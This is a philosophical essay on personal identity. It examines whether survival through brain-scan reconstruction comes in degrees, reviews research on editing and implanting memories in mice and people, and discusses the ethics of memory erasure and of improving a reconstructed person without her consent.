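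The test has two problems. If Freddie thinks he survives completely either way, a unit of well-being is worth the same to him in both cases, so he could consistently split the benefits equally. The older scan also shows Freddie exactly as he is when he decides, so on the degree view a replacement built from it should be at least as much the present Freddie as one built from a scan taken six months later. It would be better to ask Freddie, just before the rebuilding, to choose between a scan from yesterday and one from nine months ago. On the degree view, he would then have a clear reason to favour yesterday's.

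Braddon-Mitchell and Miller planned an experiment but had no results when they wrote, and no one seems to have published a test of their proposal since. The nearest evidence comes from *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020), which reports two studies with 1,525 participants. In one, people imagined that a hyperspace accident was about to split them into two. Each resulting person would inherit some of their features, such as their body, personality, memories, friends or possessions, and get the rest from a random stranger of the same age and gender. Before the split, participants had to divide $100,000 of compensation between the two.

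Across the two studies, most people based their decisions on memory and personality, but also gave some weight to the body and social relations. Many identified the original with both of the resulting people. This suggests that people's generosity to a successor depends on which parts of themselves it would keep. But both successors would exist, and the money was compensation for an accident, so participants may have been deciding who had the better claim to it. Someone who thought only one of the two was really her, but wasn't sure which, could also have divided the money.

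Doubt of this kind could also explain Freddie's behaviour, as Braddon-Mitchell and Miller concede. Suppose he thinks the replacement is either completely him or not him at all, and puts the chance that it is him at 25%. Mining is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 + 20 = 40, the same as before.

Other choices could distinguish doubt about whether one survives from the belief that survival comes in degrees. Suppose someone who knew every fact about survival offered to tell Freddie whether the replacement would be him. He should mine and get 100 if the answer is yes, and have coffee and get 50 if it is no. Since he thinks there is a 25% chance of a yes, he can expect 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 50 = 62.5 on average with the answer, compared with 50 if he just goes for coffee. He should therefore be willing to give up as much as 12.5 units for the answer. On the degree view there is nothing to find out, so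 he should give up nothing.

His attitude to gambling could also show whether he thinks he would half survive or is unsure whether he would survive at all. He could choose between the imperfect replacement and a coin toss that gives him either a perfect replacement or none. On the degree view, the imperfect replacement is definitely half him, so he should prefer it if he dislikes gambling. If he only thinks there is a 50% chance that the imperfect replacement is him, both options are gambles with the same odds.

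Many people would probably pay to learn whether they would survive, since most tend to believe there is always an answer. That would be a problem for the claim that the degree view best explains how people choose, though people could be wrong that there is always an answer.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller object that the appeal to doubt requires a fact for Freddie to be unsure about, such as an exact amount of memory loss he could survive, and they don't believe there are any such facts beyond those about bodies, minds and desires. A reductionist should find this persuasive, but a believer in souls has no reason to. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also argue that Freddie can be cautious without any beliefs about the nature of survival. This is less convincing, because someone can wonder whether he will wake up after a collapse without a theory of survival.

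### Could a large enough payoff justify almost any loss?

If Freddie can trade degrees of survival against well-being, enough well-being should make up for losing nearly all of himself. Suppose Annie's ordinary future would give her 50 units of well-being, and she could destroy her body to bring about someone who is 0.000000001 her. On this arithmetic, she should do it if that person would have more than 50 billion units. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller agree that this would be absurd. Their first reply is that humans can enjoy only so much well-being, so no human successor could have enough to make up for being so little of her.

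This limit protects happy people much better than unhappy ones. If nobody can get more than 100 units and Annie's future as things stand is worth 50, she should never accept a successor who is less than half her. But if her future is worth only 5, as much as Jenny's coffee, a successor who is slightly more than 0.05 her could be worth accepting.

The limit also doesn't apply if the successor can enjoy far more than a human can. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that people like Annie cannot detect very small differences in degree, such as between 0.01111 and 0.01112. Some degrees will therefore be too low for her to distinguish from zero, and no benefit to a successor at such a degree would give her a reason to destroy herself.

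This seems to bring back a threshold. Suppose Annie can't distinguish anything below 0.01 from zero. A payoff of a million units to someone who is 0.011 her is then worth 11,000, far more than her ordinary future, while the same payoff to someone who is 0.009 her is worth nothing. A trivial difference between two successors would decide whether she should give up her life, which is the kind of extreme sensitivity to small differences that made a fatal switch hard to believe in.

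Annie's concern could instead fade gradually to nothing as the degree approaches 0.01. The successor at 0.011 would then count for very little, and the value of a given payoff to her would not jump suddenly. But there would still be a cut-off below which no payoff, however large, could matter to her. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reject thresholds elsewhere because people don't care about exact cut-offs, and there is no obvious reason for them to care about this one.

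They can say that this limit comes only from what Annie can detect. But a quantity isn't zero just because nobody notices it. Nobody can feel the difference between a one-in-a-million and a two-in-a-million risk of death, yet in a country of 60 million people it amounts to about 60 extra deaths. A more natural reply would be that there are some things Annie won't trade. She might insist on keeping a good part of herself before considering any payoff. That is also a threshold, but it concerns what she is willing to trade, and she could admit that she chose it somewhat arbitrarily.

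Making many copies creates a similar problem. If each of a thousand copies could be fully Freddie, having them all made would multiply his payoff by a thousand. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller therefore hold that the degrees of all the copies can't add up to more than 1. If Freddie had $1,000 to leave to two equally good copies, he would naturally give each $500. Similarly, each copy is 0.5 Freddie. The degree to which one copy is Freddie then depends on whether there is another, even if the two never meet. Parfit would object that each copy has everything a sole survivor would have had.

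### Caring less without surviving less

Older accounts also allow for weak connections between a person at two times, but most of them treat something other than identity as a matter of degree. In his 1973 paper, Parfit held that identity over time is all-or-nothing in its logic but has degrees in its nature, because the facts that make someone "the same person" can hold more or less strongly. He suggested that a convict who is only weakly connected to himself at the time of his crime may deserve less punishment, much as an accomplice deserves less if he played a smaller part.

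In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit applied the same idea to concern for one's own future. He noted that many people care less about the distant future simply because it is distant. Others care less because fewer of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it, which he thought couldn't be irrational. He was arguing that self-interest may matter less than people think, not that saving for old age is any less in a person's self-interest, since self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a life. He added in a note that neglecting one's later selves might still be morally questionable, because they have no say in the decision.

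Jeff McMahan later developed the idea of time-relative interests. On this view, the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how strongly her present mind is linked to her mind when she would enjoy it. He used this to explain why death may be less bad for a newborn than for a twenty-year-old, although the newborn loses more years. The newborn has very few psychological links to the adult it would have become.

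Freddie could use the same method without thinking that survival has degrees. If he gives a payoff to the replacement a quarter of the weight he would give a payoff to himself tomorrow, he again gets 40 for mining and 50 for coffee. The results are the same whether the replacement is a quarter of Freddie or Freddie cares a quarter as much about what it receives, so his choices can't show that identity comes in degrees.

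Braddon-Mitchell and Miller close this gap with what they call a desire-first view. On this view, a future person is Freddie partly because Freddie cares about him in a special way, for instance by looking forward to his experiences. On the usual account, Freddie should care in this way because that person will be him. If such caring comes in degrees, a future person can be Freddie to a degree. The desire-first view also explains how another miner, Johnnie, could refuse to rely on backups without making a mistake. Johnnie wants his body to continue, so he would not survive a collapse that Freddie would partly survive.

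Freddie can't survive as just anything he likes. The relation he cares about must be one that a fully informed and rational person could organise such concern around, so he can't survive as a rubbish bin. But this view still seems to make survival too easy. If the mining company, which wants its workers to take more risks, persuaded Johnnie to care about his memories and not his body, it would apparently have made the mine safer for him.

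The view also allows the degree to which two people are the same person to depend on whose point of view is taken. In one of Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's examples, a later person is 0.7 the earlier person from the earlier person's point of view, but the earlier person is only 0.4 the later person from the later person's point of view. The new Ruth might therefore think of herself as completely Ruth, while Ruth, before the scan, would have regarded her as barely half Ruth.

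Numerical identity can't work like this, and most philosophers don't think it has degrees. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller prefer to treat "the same person" as referring to a relation between short-lived stages of a life, rather than to numerical identity. Like similarity, this relation can be stronger or weaker. This brings them much closer to Parfit than their title suggests. They agree with him that the important relation has degrees, and differ mainly over whether to call it being the same person and how far it depends on what people want.

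Steuwer questions whether weaker connections should reduce concern at all. Suppose a man learns that he will develop Alzheimer's disease and be tortured after he has lost many of his memories and plans. Steuwer thinks the man should be just as horrified by the torture as if he were going to stay healthy. People want to keep their memories, but it doesn't follow that they should care less about themselves once the memories are gone. Steuwer compares this with parents who badly want their child to be happy and successful but don't love the child less if that doesn't happen.

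This is a serious problem for Freddie's arithmetic, which applies to pain as well as pleasure. If the replacement were going to suffer 100 units of pain, the arithmetic implies that Freddie should count it as only 25 and accept it in return for slightly more than 25 units of pleasure for himself tonight. That seems callous, or at least imprudent. Discounting is more plausible for goods that depend on a person's own projects. If Freddie started writing a novel after the scan, the replacement won't know it exists, so finding a publisher for it would mean much less to him. A single number for how much of Freddie remains is probably too simple, because different benefits and harms depend on different parts of him.

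### Is growing older a partial death?

The American philosopher David Lewis tried to show that identity and psychological connections both matter in survival, because they go together. He treated a person as a series of stages, each connected strongly enough to all the others. He applied this to Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. Suppose Methuselah's memory and character fade so completely that stages more than 137 years apart aren't connected strongly enough. On this view, his life is too long to be the life of one person and consists of many overlapping persons, each lasting 137 years.

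On Lewis's account, Methuselah on his 500th birthday is a stage of many persons: one who began at 363 and ends that day, one who begins that day and will last until 637, and all those in between. For everyday purposes, Lewis could count them as one man because they share their present stage. Nobody partly survives on this account, since each person exists completely until it ends. But it is hard to believe that somebody's existence ends on that birthday when Methuselah goes to bed as usual and wakes up the next day with the same memories. Parfit made a similar objection using a person who divides in two, and argued that identity and what matters differ in Lewis's account. The cut-off at 137 years is also as arbitrary as choosing any one switch as the fatal one.

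Lewis thought that ordinary lives are too short for this to matter, and he called it "an extravagance" for people to say that they will be a different person in later life. Parfit disagreed. The remark can be true if it means only that someone will have changed a great deal. But someone else would replace them only if continuity broke as well as connections weakening. A woman of eighty may have little in common with the girl she was at eight, but the girl has not died if there was no such break.

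People who grade only concern can give this reply, but it is harder for those who grade survival itself, because the connections between the woman and the girl are weak by any measure. For simplicity, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller treat Freddie the next day as fully Freddie, but they admit the true figure may be slightly below 1. If so, everyone loses a little of themselves every day, and perhaps most of themselves by old age. Some people feel this way about change. Parfit quotes a passage in which Proust's narrator dreads no longer grieving for the people he loves. The narrator calls that future indifference a death of the self, followed by a resurrection as a different self. But people rarely mourn the gradual changes of an ordinary life as they mourn a death.

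People who think survival comes in degrees could avoid this result by grading continuity instead of connectedness. Steuwer considers a version in which a life is only as continuous as its weakest link. Slow ageing then barely reduces continuity, since every link is strong, while a sudden loss like Ruth's reduces it a lot. But he finds the results implausible. St Paul changed dramatically once, on the road to Damascus, and otherwise had a life with a clear direction. Someone who drifted from one set of convictions to another for decades, without ever changing as much at once, would count as more continuous than Paul. Ruth's score could also never recover, however steadily she lived after the scan. Steuwer concludes that continuity makes more sense as all-or-nothing.

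Losing the memory of a day raises a different difficulty. Suppose the company scans Freddie at eight in the morning and the mine collapses at five. His replacement wakes up with nine hours missing. Some sedatives cause similar gaps, so that patients talk during a minor procedure and remember none of it later. Few people would say that the person who was talking died when the drug wore off. If the patient has only forgotten, it seems excessive to call Freddie's missing nine hours a death.

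The cases differ causally. The sedated patient's brain carries on, so the person who wakes up comes from the person who was talking, even though the conversation left no memory. The replacement comes from Freddie as he was at eight o'clock, so nothing Freddie thought or felt in the mine influences the replacement. By the usual causal definition, the man in the mine at five therefore has no psychological connection to the replacement, although they share nearly all their memories. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller notice this but simply assume that a backup can still be the same person.

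On a strict view of causes, the man underground at five is about to die, and someone very like him will continue from that morning. On a looser view, he is about to forget his day at work. Anyone who thinks a perfect reconstruction is as good as survival has reason to prefer the looser view, since it would be odd if a scan made at five would have saved Freddie but one made nine hours earlier could save nothing of him. The loss may still be serious. If Freddie's daughter was born that morning after the scan, the replacement will not remember meeting her. But a father could lose the same kind of memory to a head injury, and his family would treat him as someone who had missed the day.

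## What do memory erasure and false memories do to a person?

Freddie's replacement would lack the memory of a day because no scan had recorded it. Builders with a complete record could still remove a day on purpose, or add one that never happened. Experiments on animals and people give some idea of what such edits involve, though none comes close to rewriting a human past.

### Four ways to edit a memory

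Suppose Helen, a bank clerk, once spent an hour face down on the floor of her branch while two armed men in motorcycle helmets emptied the safe. She has had nightmares ever since, and the sight of a motorcycle helmet makes her heart pound.

An editor could erase the hour, so that Helen remembered unlocking the door that morning and then sitting in an ambulance. The editor could instead weaken the memory's emotional force, so that she still recalled the guns and the helmets, but calmly. The editor could also alter the content, perhaps by turning the guns into obvious toys, or insert something that never happened, such as a memory of chasing off a burglar in her twenties, in the hope of making her braver.

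Altering or inserting memories gives Helen false beliefs directly. Weakening a memory need not, since she could keep all her earlier beliefs. Erasure is in between, because people who remember nothing of an event often assume it didn't happen. Whether erasure deceives Helen therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone tells her about it.

### Artificial memories in mice

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues showed in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013) that mice can learn to fear a place where nothing bad has ever happened to them. They used genetically modified mice and a virus to make active brain cells produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the animals' food blocked this process, so withdrawing the drug briefly let the researchers tag only the cells active during that time. Light from an implanted optical fibre could later reactivate those cells.

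Researchers tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while mice explored a harmless box. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, explain that this region suits the method because any one place activates only 2–6% of its cells. The next day the mice received foot shocks in a second box while light reactivated the cells tagged in the first. When the eight mice returned to the first box, they froze, a sign of fear, although they had never been shocked there. They did not freeze more than usual in a third box. Six control mice, whose tagged cells did not respond to light, showed no such fear of the first box.

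These mice had visited the first box, so the experiment changed what the place meant to them but did not invent a visit. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, went further by replacing both the smell and the outcome with brain stimulation. They stimulated the nerve cells that respond to a particular smell together with a pathway that signals either something unpleasant or something rewarding. Mice then avoided or approached the real smell, depending on which pathway the researchers had used. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* describes the smell as cherry blossom and notes that the animals had never smelled it or felt a shock. The mice acquired a link between an odour and a good or bad outcome, which is far simpler than a memory of an event.

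Researchers have also changed the strength of memories and the feelings attached to them. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) reviews experiments in which reactivating the cells for a frightening place during a rewarding experience switched the association from fear to reward, and the other way round. In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) changed the chemical packaging around a single gene, *Arc*, in tagged cells. Turning the gene down made mice freeze less in a box where they had received a shock, and turning it up made them freeze more. This worked even when the researchers began four days after the shock, once the memory had settled, and in one experiment they reversed the strengthening in the same animals. The method changes how strongly a mouse reacts but not what it reacts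 to.

Complete erasure is difficult to prove. Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu, in *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, discuss a report that mice completely lost painful memories when researchers made them produce too much of a certain protein. But a mouse that no longer freezes may still have the memory and be unable to retrieve it. In several studies that Colón and colleagues review, a drug that blocks protein production seemed to erase a fear memory, until light on the tagged cells brought the fear back. An edited reconstruction might likewise answer every question as if the memory were gone, while enough of it remained in her brain to be revived later.

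It is also somewhat unclear what the light does. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) stimulated tagged cells while recording from another part of the hippocampus. Untagged cells also adjusted their firing, and the cells kept their usual relations to one another, so the network did not simply copy the stimulated pattern. Someone editing a memory therefore could not assume that activating the right cells would make the brain replay the intended scene.

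### Weakening fear in people

The human research depends on a theory called reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable and the brain has to store it again. Propranolol, a heart drug, blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and related chemicals. If a patient takes it around the time she recalls a trauma, she might store the memory again with less fear.

The first results were encouraging. *Propranolol, post-traumatic stress disorder, and intensive care* describes a study in which Alain Brunet and colleagues asked patients with long-standing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to describe their trauma, then gave them a single dose of propranolol. A week later, reminders of the trauma produced weaker bodily reactions in these patients than in those who had not had the drug. In 2018 Brunet's group reported a trial with 61 patients, in which those who took propranolol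 before recalling the trauma, once a week for up to six weeks, improved more than those who took a placebo.

A similar French trial with 66 patients had less clear results. Both groups improved during treatment, with no significant difference between them. Three months later, however, the propranolol group had continued to improve and the placebo group had got worse. Describing a trauma six times is much like exposure therapy, an established treatment, so some of the improvement in both trials may have come from the retelling rather than the drug.

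Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, combined seven trials with 251 participants and found about a third less risk of a bad outcome with propranolol (risk ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). But they pooled trials that tried to prevent PTSD in the hours after an accident with trials that treated people who had been ill for months, and the comparison was sometimes a placebo, sometimes no drug and once an antidepressant, so it is hard to know what the single figure measures. Astill Wright, Horstmann and colleagues (2021), in *Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing*, reviewed 25 trials of a wider range of methods and found a large benefit from reconsolidation treatments for existing PTSD, but judged that most of the trials had a significant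 risk of bias.

Laboratory results have been harder to replicate. Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam taught healthy volunteers to fear a harmless signal, and reported that propranolol removed the fear but left their knowledge of what the signal meant intact. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) tried the procedure again with 44 people and found no reduction in fear. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports another failure by the group, this time with volunteers who had learned the fear only weakly. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group also failed to replicate one of its own results.

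Kindt's group has generally explained such failures by supposing that the volunteers' memories never became unstable. That may be right, but the theory is difficult to test if the only sign of instability is that the drug works. Another team's result, in *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, suggests a less favourable explanation. Volunteers showed less fear of the signal they had recalled than of one they had not, but comparison with a placebo showed that the drug had not erased their fear of the first signal and that their fear of the second had grown. Attempts without drugs have failed too. *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* cites a team that failed seven times to reproduce a well-known demonstration of reconsolidation in human skill learning.

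### Producing false memories by suggestion

A misleading question can change what people remember, without any drug or implant. In a 1978 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car at a road junction, then asked a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Many later chose the slide with the wrong sign as the one they had seen. *False memories in forensic psychology* sharply distinguishes changing a detail like this from making someone believe in an entire false episode.

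Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell attempted that in 1995. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* recounts that they sent 24 participants four short stories about their own childhoods, supposedly from a relative. Three were true. The researchers had made up the fourth with the relative's help. In it, the participant got lost in a shopping centre at about five, cried, and met an elderly woman who helped. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then had two interviews. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* reports that around 25% partly or fully remembered the false event by the last interview.

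That is about six people, so the result needed repeating. In 2023 Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study with 123 participants and counted 35% as having a false memory. Researchers disagree about how many of these people have something that feels like a real memory. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* points out that implantation studies do not systematically measure how strongly participants believed in the event beforehand. Someone who says "I suppose I was crying" may be trusting his mother's word and picturing the scene. Children also do get lost in shops without their mothers remembering it years later, so some of the memories counted as false may be real.

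Nobody can choose an old memory in a human brain and delete or rewrite it, which Helen's editor would need to do. The mouse techniques require altered genes or viruses and fibres in the brain, and the most precise of them tag cells while the memory is forming. Nobody tagged Helen's cells during the robbery. Propranolol may reduce her fear but won't remove her memory of that hour. Suggestion can get her to half accept a false story, but it works on only a minority of people and leaves the details to her imagination.

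Builders with a complete scan would not need fibres or viruses, because they could edit the scan before making the brain. But they would still have to find the memory of the robbery among trillions of synapses, and they might not be able to do that even if they could copy the brain accurately.

### Why a small edit may not stay small

Even the mouse experiments had side effects on other memories. When Ramirez and colleagues returned their mice to the box where the shocks had happened, the animals with the false memory were less afraid of it than the controls were. The false memory had apparently interfered with the true one. The cells that respond to different experiences also overlap. The sets of cells active in two different boxes overlapped by only about 1% in the dentate gyrus, but by about 30% in CA1, a neighbouring region where the researchers could not create a false memory. An editor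 who disabled every CA1 cell involved in one memory could easily damage others.

Even if each memory had its own cells, erasing one could still cause problems, because memories refer to one another. Helen told her husband about the robbery that night, gave evidence at the trial, became friends with the colleague who had lain beside her, and left the bank. Her memories of these events still make sense if the editor erases only her experience of lying on the floor and leaves her knowing that there was a robbery. She is then like someone with a concussion who knows about the crash from other people.

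If the editor removed Helen's memory of the robbery completely, she would remember a trial with no crime and a friendship with no beginning, and she would avoid motorcycle helmets without knowing why. The editor could remove the trial and the friendship as well, but the friend came to her fiftieth birthday party and recommended her present job, so those memories would have to change too. If the editor left the contradictions alone, Helen would probably notice them and start asking questions.

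Now suppose that Helen is suffering because her nine-year-old son, Daniel, died, and that the editor wants to spare her by removing all trace of him. Deleting a single hour or year would not be enough, because he appears in some 3,300 days of her life, and in her pregnancy and everything she did because she was expecting him. He is the reason she chose her house and knows the names of dinosaurs. She still wakes at small noises in the night, and her body has a scar from his birth.

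Keeping only the bare fact, which works well for the robbery, would defeat the purpose here, because a woman who knew that she had had a son but could not remember his face might suffer more than before. So the editor has to invent memories. If the small bedroom belonged to a lodger, the lodger needs a name, a job and a reason for leaving, and Helen's husband must have met him. Each invented detail requires others. The editor would also have to decide what to do with Helen's patience, which she may have learned by looking after Daniel, and with her love for a son she no longer remembers.

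An ordinary patient would soon discover the edit, because photographs, neighbours and grandparents would contradict the new version. A person reconstructed a century after her death might not, since nobody who had known Daniel would be alive to mention him. This kind of editing could therefore be easier to hide from a reconstructed person.

The more carefully the editor removes contradictions, the less likely Helen is to learn the truth. Leaving a gap and telling her about it is cruder but avoids most of the invention. Telling people the truth afterwards may also undo some false memories. *Unringing the bell* reports that, after a new version of the shopping-centre study, researchers successfully debriefed participants by explaining that the event was false. But those participants had believed in one minor childhood incident for weeks, whereas Helen would have to stop believing in the lodger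 and then learn that she had lost a son.

### The ethics of forgetting

In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics warned that drugs that dull memory could make terrible things seem less terrible than they are. It imagined that someone who witnesses a murder and takes a pill so the memory won't haunt him may come to see the killing as more tolerable than it was. The Council also feared that people would overestimate their power to choose who they are by choosing what to remember.

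Defenders of therapeutic forgetting, such as the law professor Adam Kolber, reply that the brain's natural reaction is not a reliable measure of how bad something was. Stress hormones can fix a memory so firmly that a survivor relives it for decades, and her nightmares don't make her view of the crime more accurate than a calm witness's. This argument is convincing for people as badly affected as Helen, but less so for a witness who would have recovered anyway, and for whom being upset for a few months was part of understanding what he had seen.

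A more sceptical defence is that everyone's memory is unreliable, so there is little truth to protect. The false-memory studies give this some support, but misremembering the colour of a car is hardly comparable to not knowing that one had a child. People also correct ordinary mistakes by talking to others and looking at old letters, which they could no longer do if an editor had removed every contradiction.

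The Council also worried about people who owe it to others to remember, such as a witness who may have to testify, or a man who has hurt someone and ought not to take a pill for his remorse. In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) argue that individuals may decide for themselves whether to modify a memory so long as they do not harm others or themselves in certain ways, and have no prima facie duty to keep it (a duty that holds unless something more important outweighs it). On these terms, Helen could remove the fear from her memory of the robbery, and could give evidence first if there was still a trial to come. The attacker could not dull his remorse, at least if doing so would make him more likely to attack someone else.

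Daniel's case is harder for them. If he were alive, erasing Helen's memories of him would leave a boy whose mother did not know him, so both conditions would rule it out. Because he is dead, it is less clear whether she has a duty to remember him. The erasure would surely harm her husband, who would have to grieve alone and lie to her every day. Some parents would add that they owe it to the child himself to remember him.

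The philosopher Alexandre Erler thinks the Council was wrong to base its case on a threat to identity. He argues that memory editing can instead threaten authenticity, or being true to oneself, by making a life less truthful and by stopping people from responding to past events as they have reason to. Suppose a man erases the memory of a friend's betrayal and goes on confiding in the friend. He still has reason to be wary, but the edit leaves him unable to act on it.

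A defender of the edit can say that authenticity is only one good among several, and that a person may reasonably give up some of it to be able to sleep. Erler allows for this, since he claims only that there is a significant moral reason against such edits. His standard may even favour some treatments. Helen has no reason to panic at a courier's helmet, so weakening that fear would bring her responses closer to what her situation calls for. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, focuses on the stories people tell about their lives, and stresses that we learn from our memories how we became who we are. Helen would seem to lose that knowledge if her memory of the robbery were erased entirely, because she would still have left the bank but could not explain why.

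All these positions were developed mainly for people who choose to change their own memories. If Helen consented, the lodger still would not be real, but she would at least have known about the deception once, whereas a reconstruction edited without her agreement would never have known about it.

### Memories of someone else's experiences

Deleting a memory removes a psychological connection between Helen and her past. Whether inserting one can add a connection, and so make up for losses elsewhere, depends on where the new memory comes from.

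The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory in 1970 to deal with an old objection to Locke. If remembering an experience already implies that it was mine, then memory can't explain what makes me the same person without circularity. Quasi-memory leaves out that implication. I quasi-remember an experience if I seem to remember having it, somebody did have it, and my apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way. Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

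Parfit illustrated quasi-memory with Jane, who agrees to have some of Paul's memory traces copied into her brain. She wakes with a vivid impression of looking across water at a white church under a dark cloud. Jane has never been to Italy, but she knows Paul has often visited Venice, so she can conclude that she is quasi-remembering something he saw.

Critics doubt that a memory would survive such a move intact. Paul may have been worrying about his marriage as he looked at the church, and Jane has no marriage to worry about. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* makes a related point about the man with Churchill's memories, who would interpret them through his own character and might draw quite different lessons. An inserted memory refers to things that are not there, which is the reverse of the problem Helen's editor faced, where other things still referred to the memory that was taken out.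 But this doesn't show that quasi-memory is impossible, because Jane might have Paul's view of the church without his worry and still learn from it what he had seen.

Suppose Ruth once spent a summer in Cornwall and the scan lost it. If the builders copy the missing traces from an older scan, the new Ruth's memory depends on the real summer in much the same way as her other memories depend on real events. People who accept reconstruction should accept it as a memory of hers. If the builders copy Agnes's summer instead, the new Ruth has a quasi-memory that connects her to Agnes. If they make up a summer, she has no quasi-memory of it, because nobody lived through it. Like the builders' lucky guess about marzipan, an invented summer would not connect her to Ruth even if every detail happened to be right.

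Rebuilding the summer from Ruth's diary is a harder case, because the real summer would then indirectly cause the memory. *The Diachronic Self* accepts unusual causes only if they support the normal working of the mind, and gives an example where the wrong sort of cause intervenes. Sarah intends to read all of Aristotle but gives up, and then a fanatical admirer of Aristotle locks her up and forces her to do it. Her old intention helped bring about the reading, but she is not carrying it out, because she reads only to stay alive. The diary memory is partly like this. If Ruth wrote that it rained on the ferry, the rain in the new memory comes from her, but the colour of the ferry, the smell of diesel and the sense of having been there come from the builders. At best, the memory preserves what Ruth recorded but gives the new woman a false impression of how she knows it.

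Parfit accepted any cause in his account of what matters, but a memory must still be caused in some way by the person's earlier experience. A scanner can provide that causal link in place of a brain, but an editor who invents a memory does not.

### From an injured survivor to a replacement

A false memory does not in itself threaten a person's survival. Many people have grown up with a wrong belief about who their father was, and nobody thinks that learning the truth turned them into someone else. Likewise, the participants who falsely remembered getting lost in a shop were the same people before and after the interviews.

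Losing the hour of the robbery would not threaten Helen's survival either. It would be a treatment if she asked for it and an injury if someone did it against her will. Losing her memories of Daniel would be a far graver injury, but she would still have the earlier Helen's childhood, marriage, opinions and temper. By Parfit's count, she would very probably keep more than half of her psychological connections. Someone who thinks, like Schechtman, that people create their identities through their life stories has more reason to hesitate, since Daniel was at the centre of Helen's story and a lodger has taken his place. Even so, the obvious description of the case is that Helen has survived and something terrible has happened to her.

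If the builders kept the unedited record, they could later offer to put the memories of Daniel back. If the woman is Helen, they would be returning something of hers, however painful. If she is someone else, they would be giving her another mother's grief, much as the surgeons gave Jane a view of Venice. Which of these is true depends on how much else in her came from Helen. The editing looks more like replacement as the editor goes on from Daniel to the house, the marriage and the years before them, because the restored memories would have less of Helen's life to rejoin and more of the editor's work around them. There is no clear point at which putting Daniel back would stop being a restoration, but an editor who insists on removing every contradiction is much more likely to get that far than one who takes out an hour and tells her that it is missing.

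## Does an unrequested improvement harm the original person?

Suppose Ruth's scan was complete and her calm came from a deliberate edit. The operator saw how much she worried and turned her anxiety down without asking her, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. The woman who wakes up is grateful and sleeps well. But someone could complain on Ruth's behalf whether or not this woman is Ruth. If she is, the operator altered Ruth's character without permission. If she isn't, Ruth is dead and the edit benefited someone else.

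After an edit this small, she is much more plausibly Ruth than a replacement. She has all of Ruth's memories and nearly all of her character, so most people who think a person can survive reconstruction at all would say Ruth has survived. The fear that she is a replacement becomes serious only if the operator also rewrites her opinions, tastes and loyalties.

Surgeons treat unconscious patients without asking them when the treatment can't wait. A surgeon who removes a burst appendix may not also straighten the patient's nose while she is asleep, even if that would improve her looks. The operator might compare himself to a surgeon, but Ruth's anxiety could have waited. He could have built her as she was, explained what he could change, and let her decide. He would have a better excuse if the unedited Ruth would have woken too terrified to decide.

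### Better off than what?

The operator may have been wrong not to ask and still not have harmed Ruth. On the comparative account, an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. There are three possible baselines for that comparison here. The operator could have built Ruth faithfully, anxiety included. He could have left the scan in storage and built nobody. Or nobody might have taken Ruth apart.

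Invented numbers can show how much the choice matters. Suppose the edited woman will have 70 units of well-being over the rest of her life. A faithful reconstruction would have 60, because she would lie awake over bills. If Ruth had never entered the machine, she would have had 80, because she would not have missed years with her brother while the scan was in storage. If nobody builds her, she has no further life, which counts as 0.

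| Baseline | Ruth's well-being on that baseline | If the edited woman is Ruth | If the edited woman is someone new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rebuild | 60 | Ruth is 10 better off | Ruth is 60 worse off |
| No rebuild | 0 | Ruth is 70 better off | No difference to Ruth |
| Never taken apart | 80 | Ruth is 10 worse off | Ruth is 80 worse off |

If the edited woman is Ruth, the cheerful edit leaves her 10 units better off by one baseline and 10 worse off by another. These results are consistent because the baselines suit different acts. An operator who would otherwise have built Ruth faithfully made her 10 units better off by editing her. Whoever took her apart and had her rebuilt in this form left her 10 units worse off overall, and the fact that one stage helped doesn't cancel that loss. If Ruth had been dying, with perhaps 5 units of well-being ahead of her, the whole procedure would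 also have benefited her.

Comparing the edit with no rebuild is very generous to the operator. By that baseline, he would have done Ruth a favour even if he had made her so miserable that she had only 1 unit to look forward to. He could even create the excuse himself by refusing to rebuild her unless he could edit her. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer but keeps her watch is still a thief, even though she is much better off than if he had stayed on the beach.

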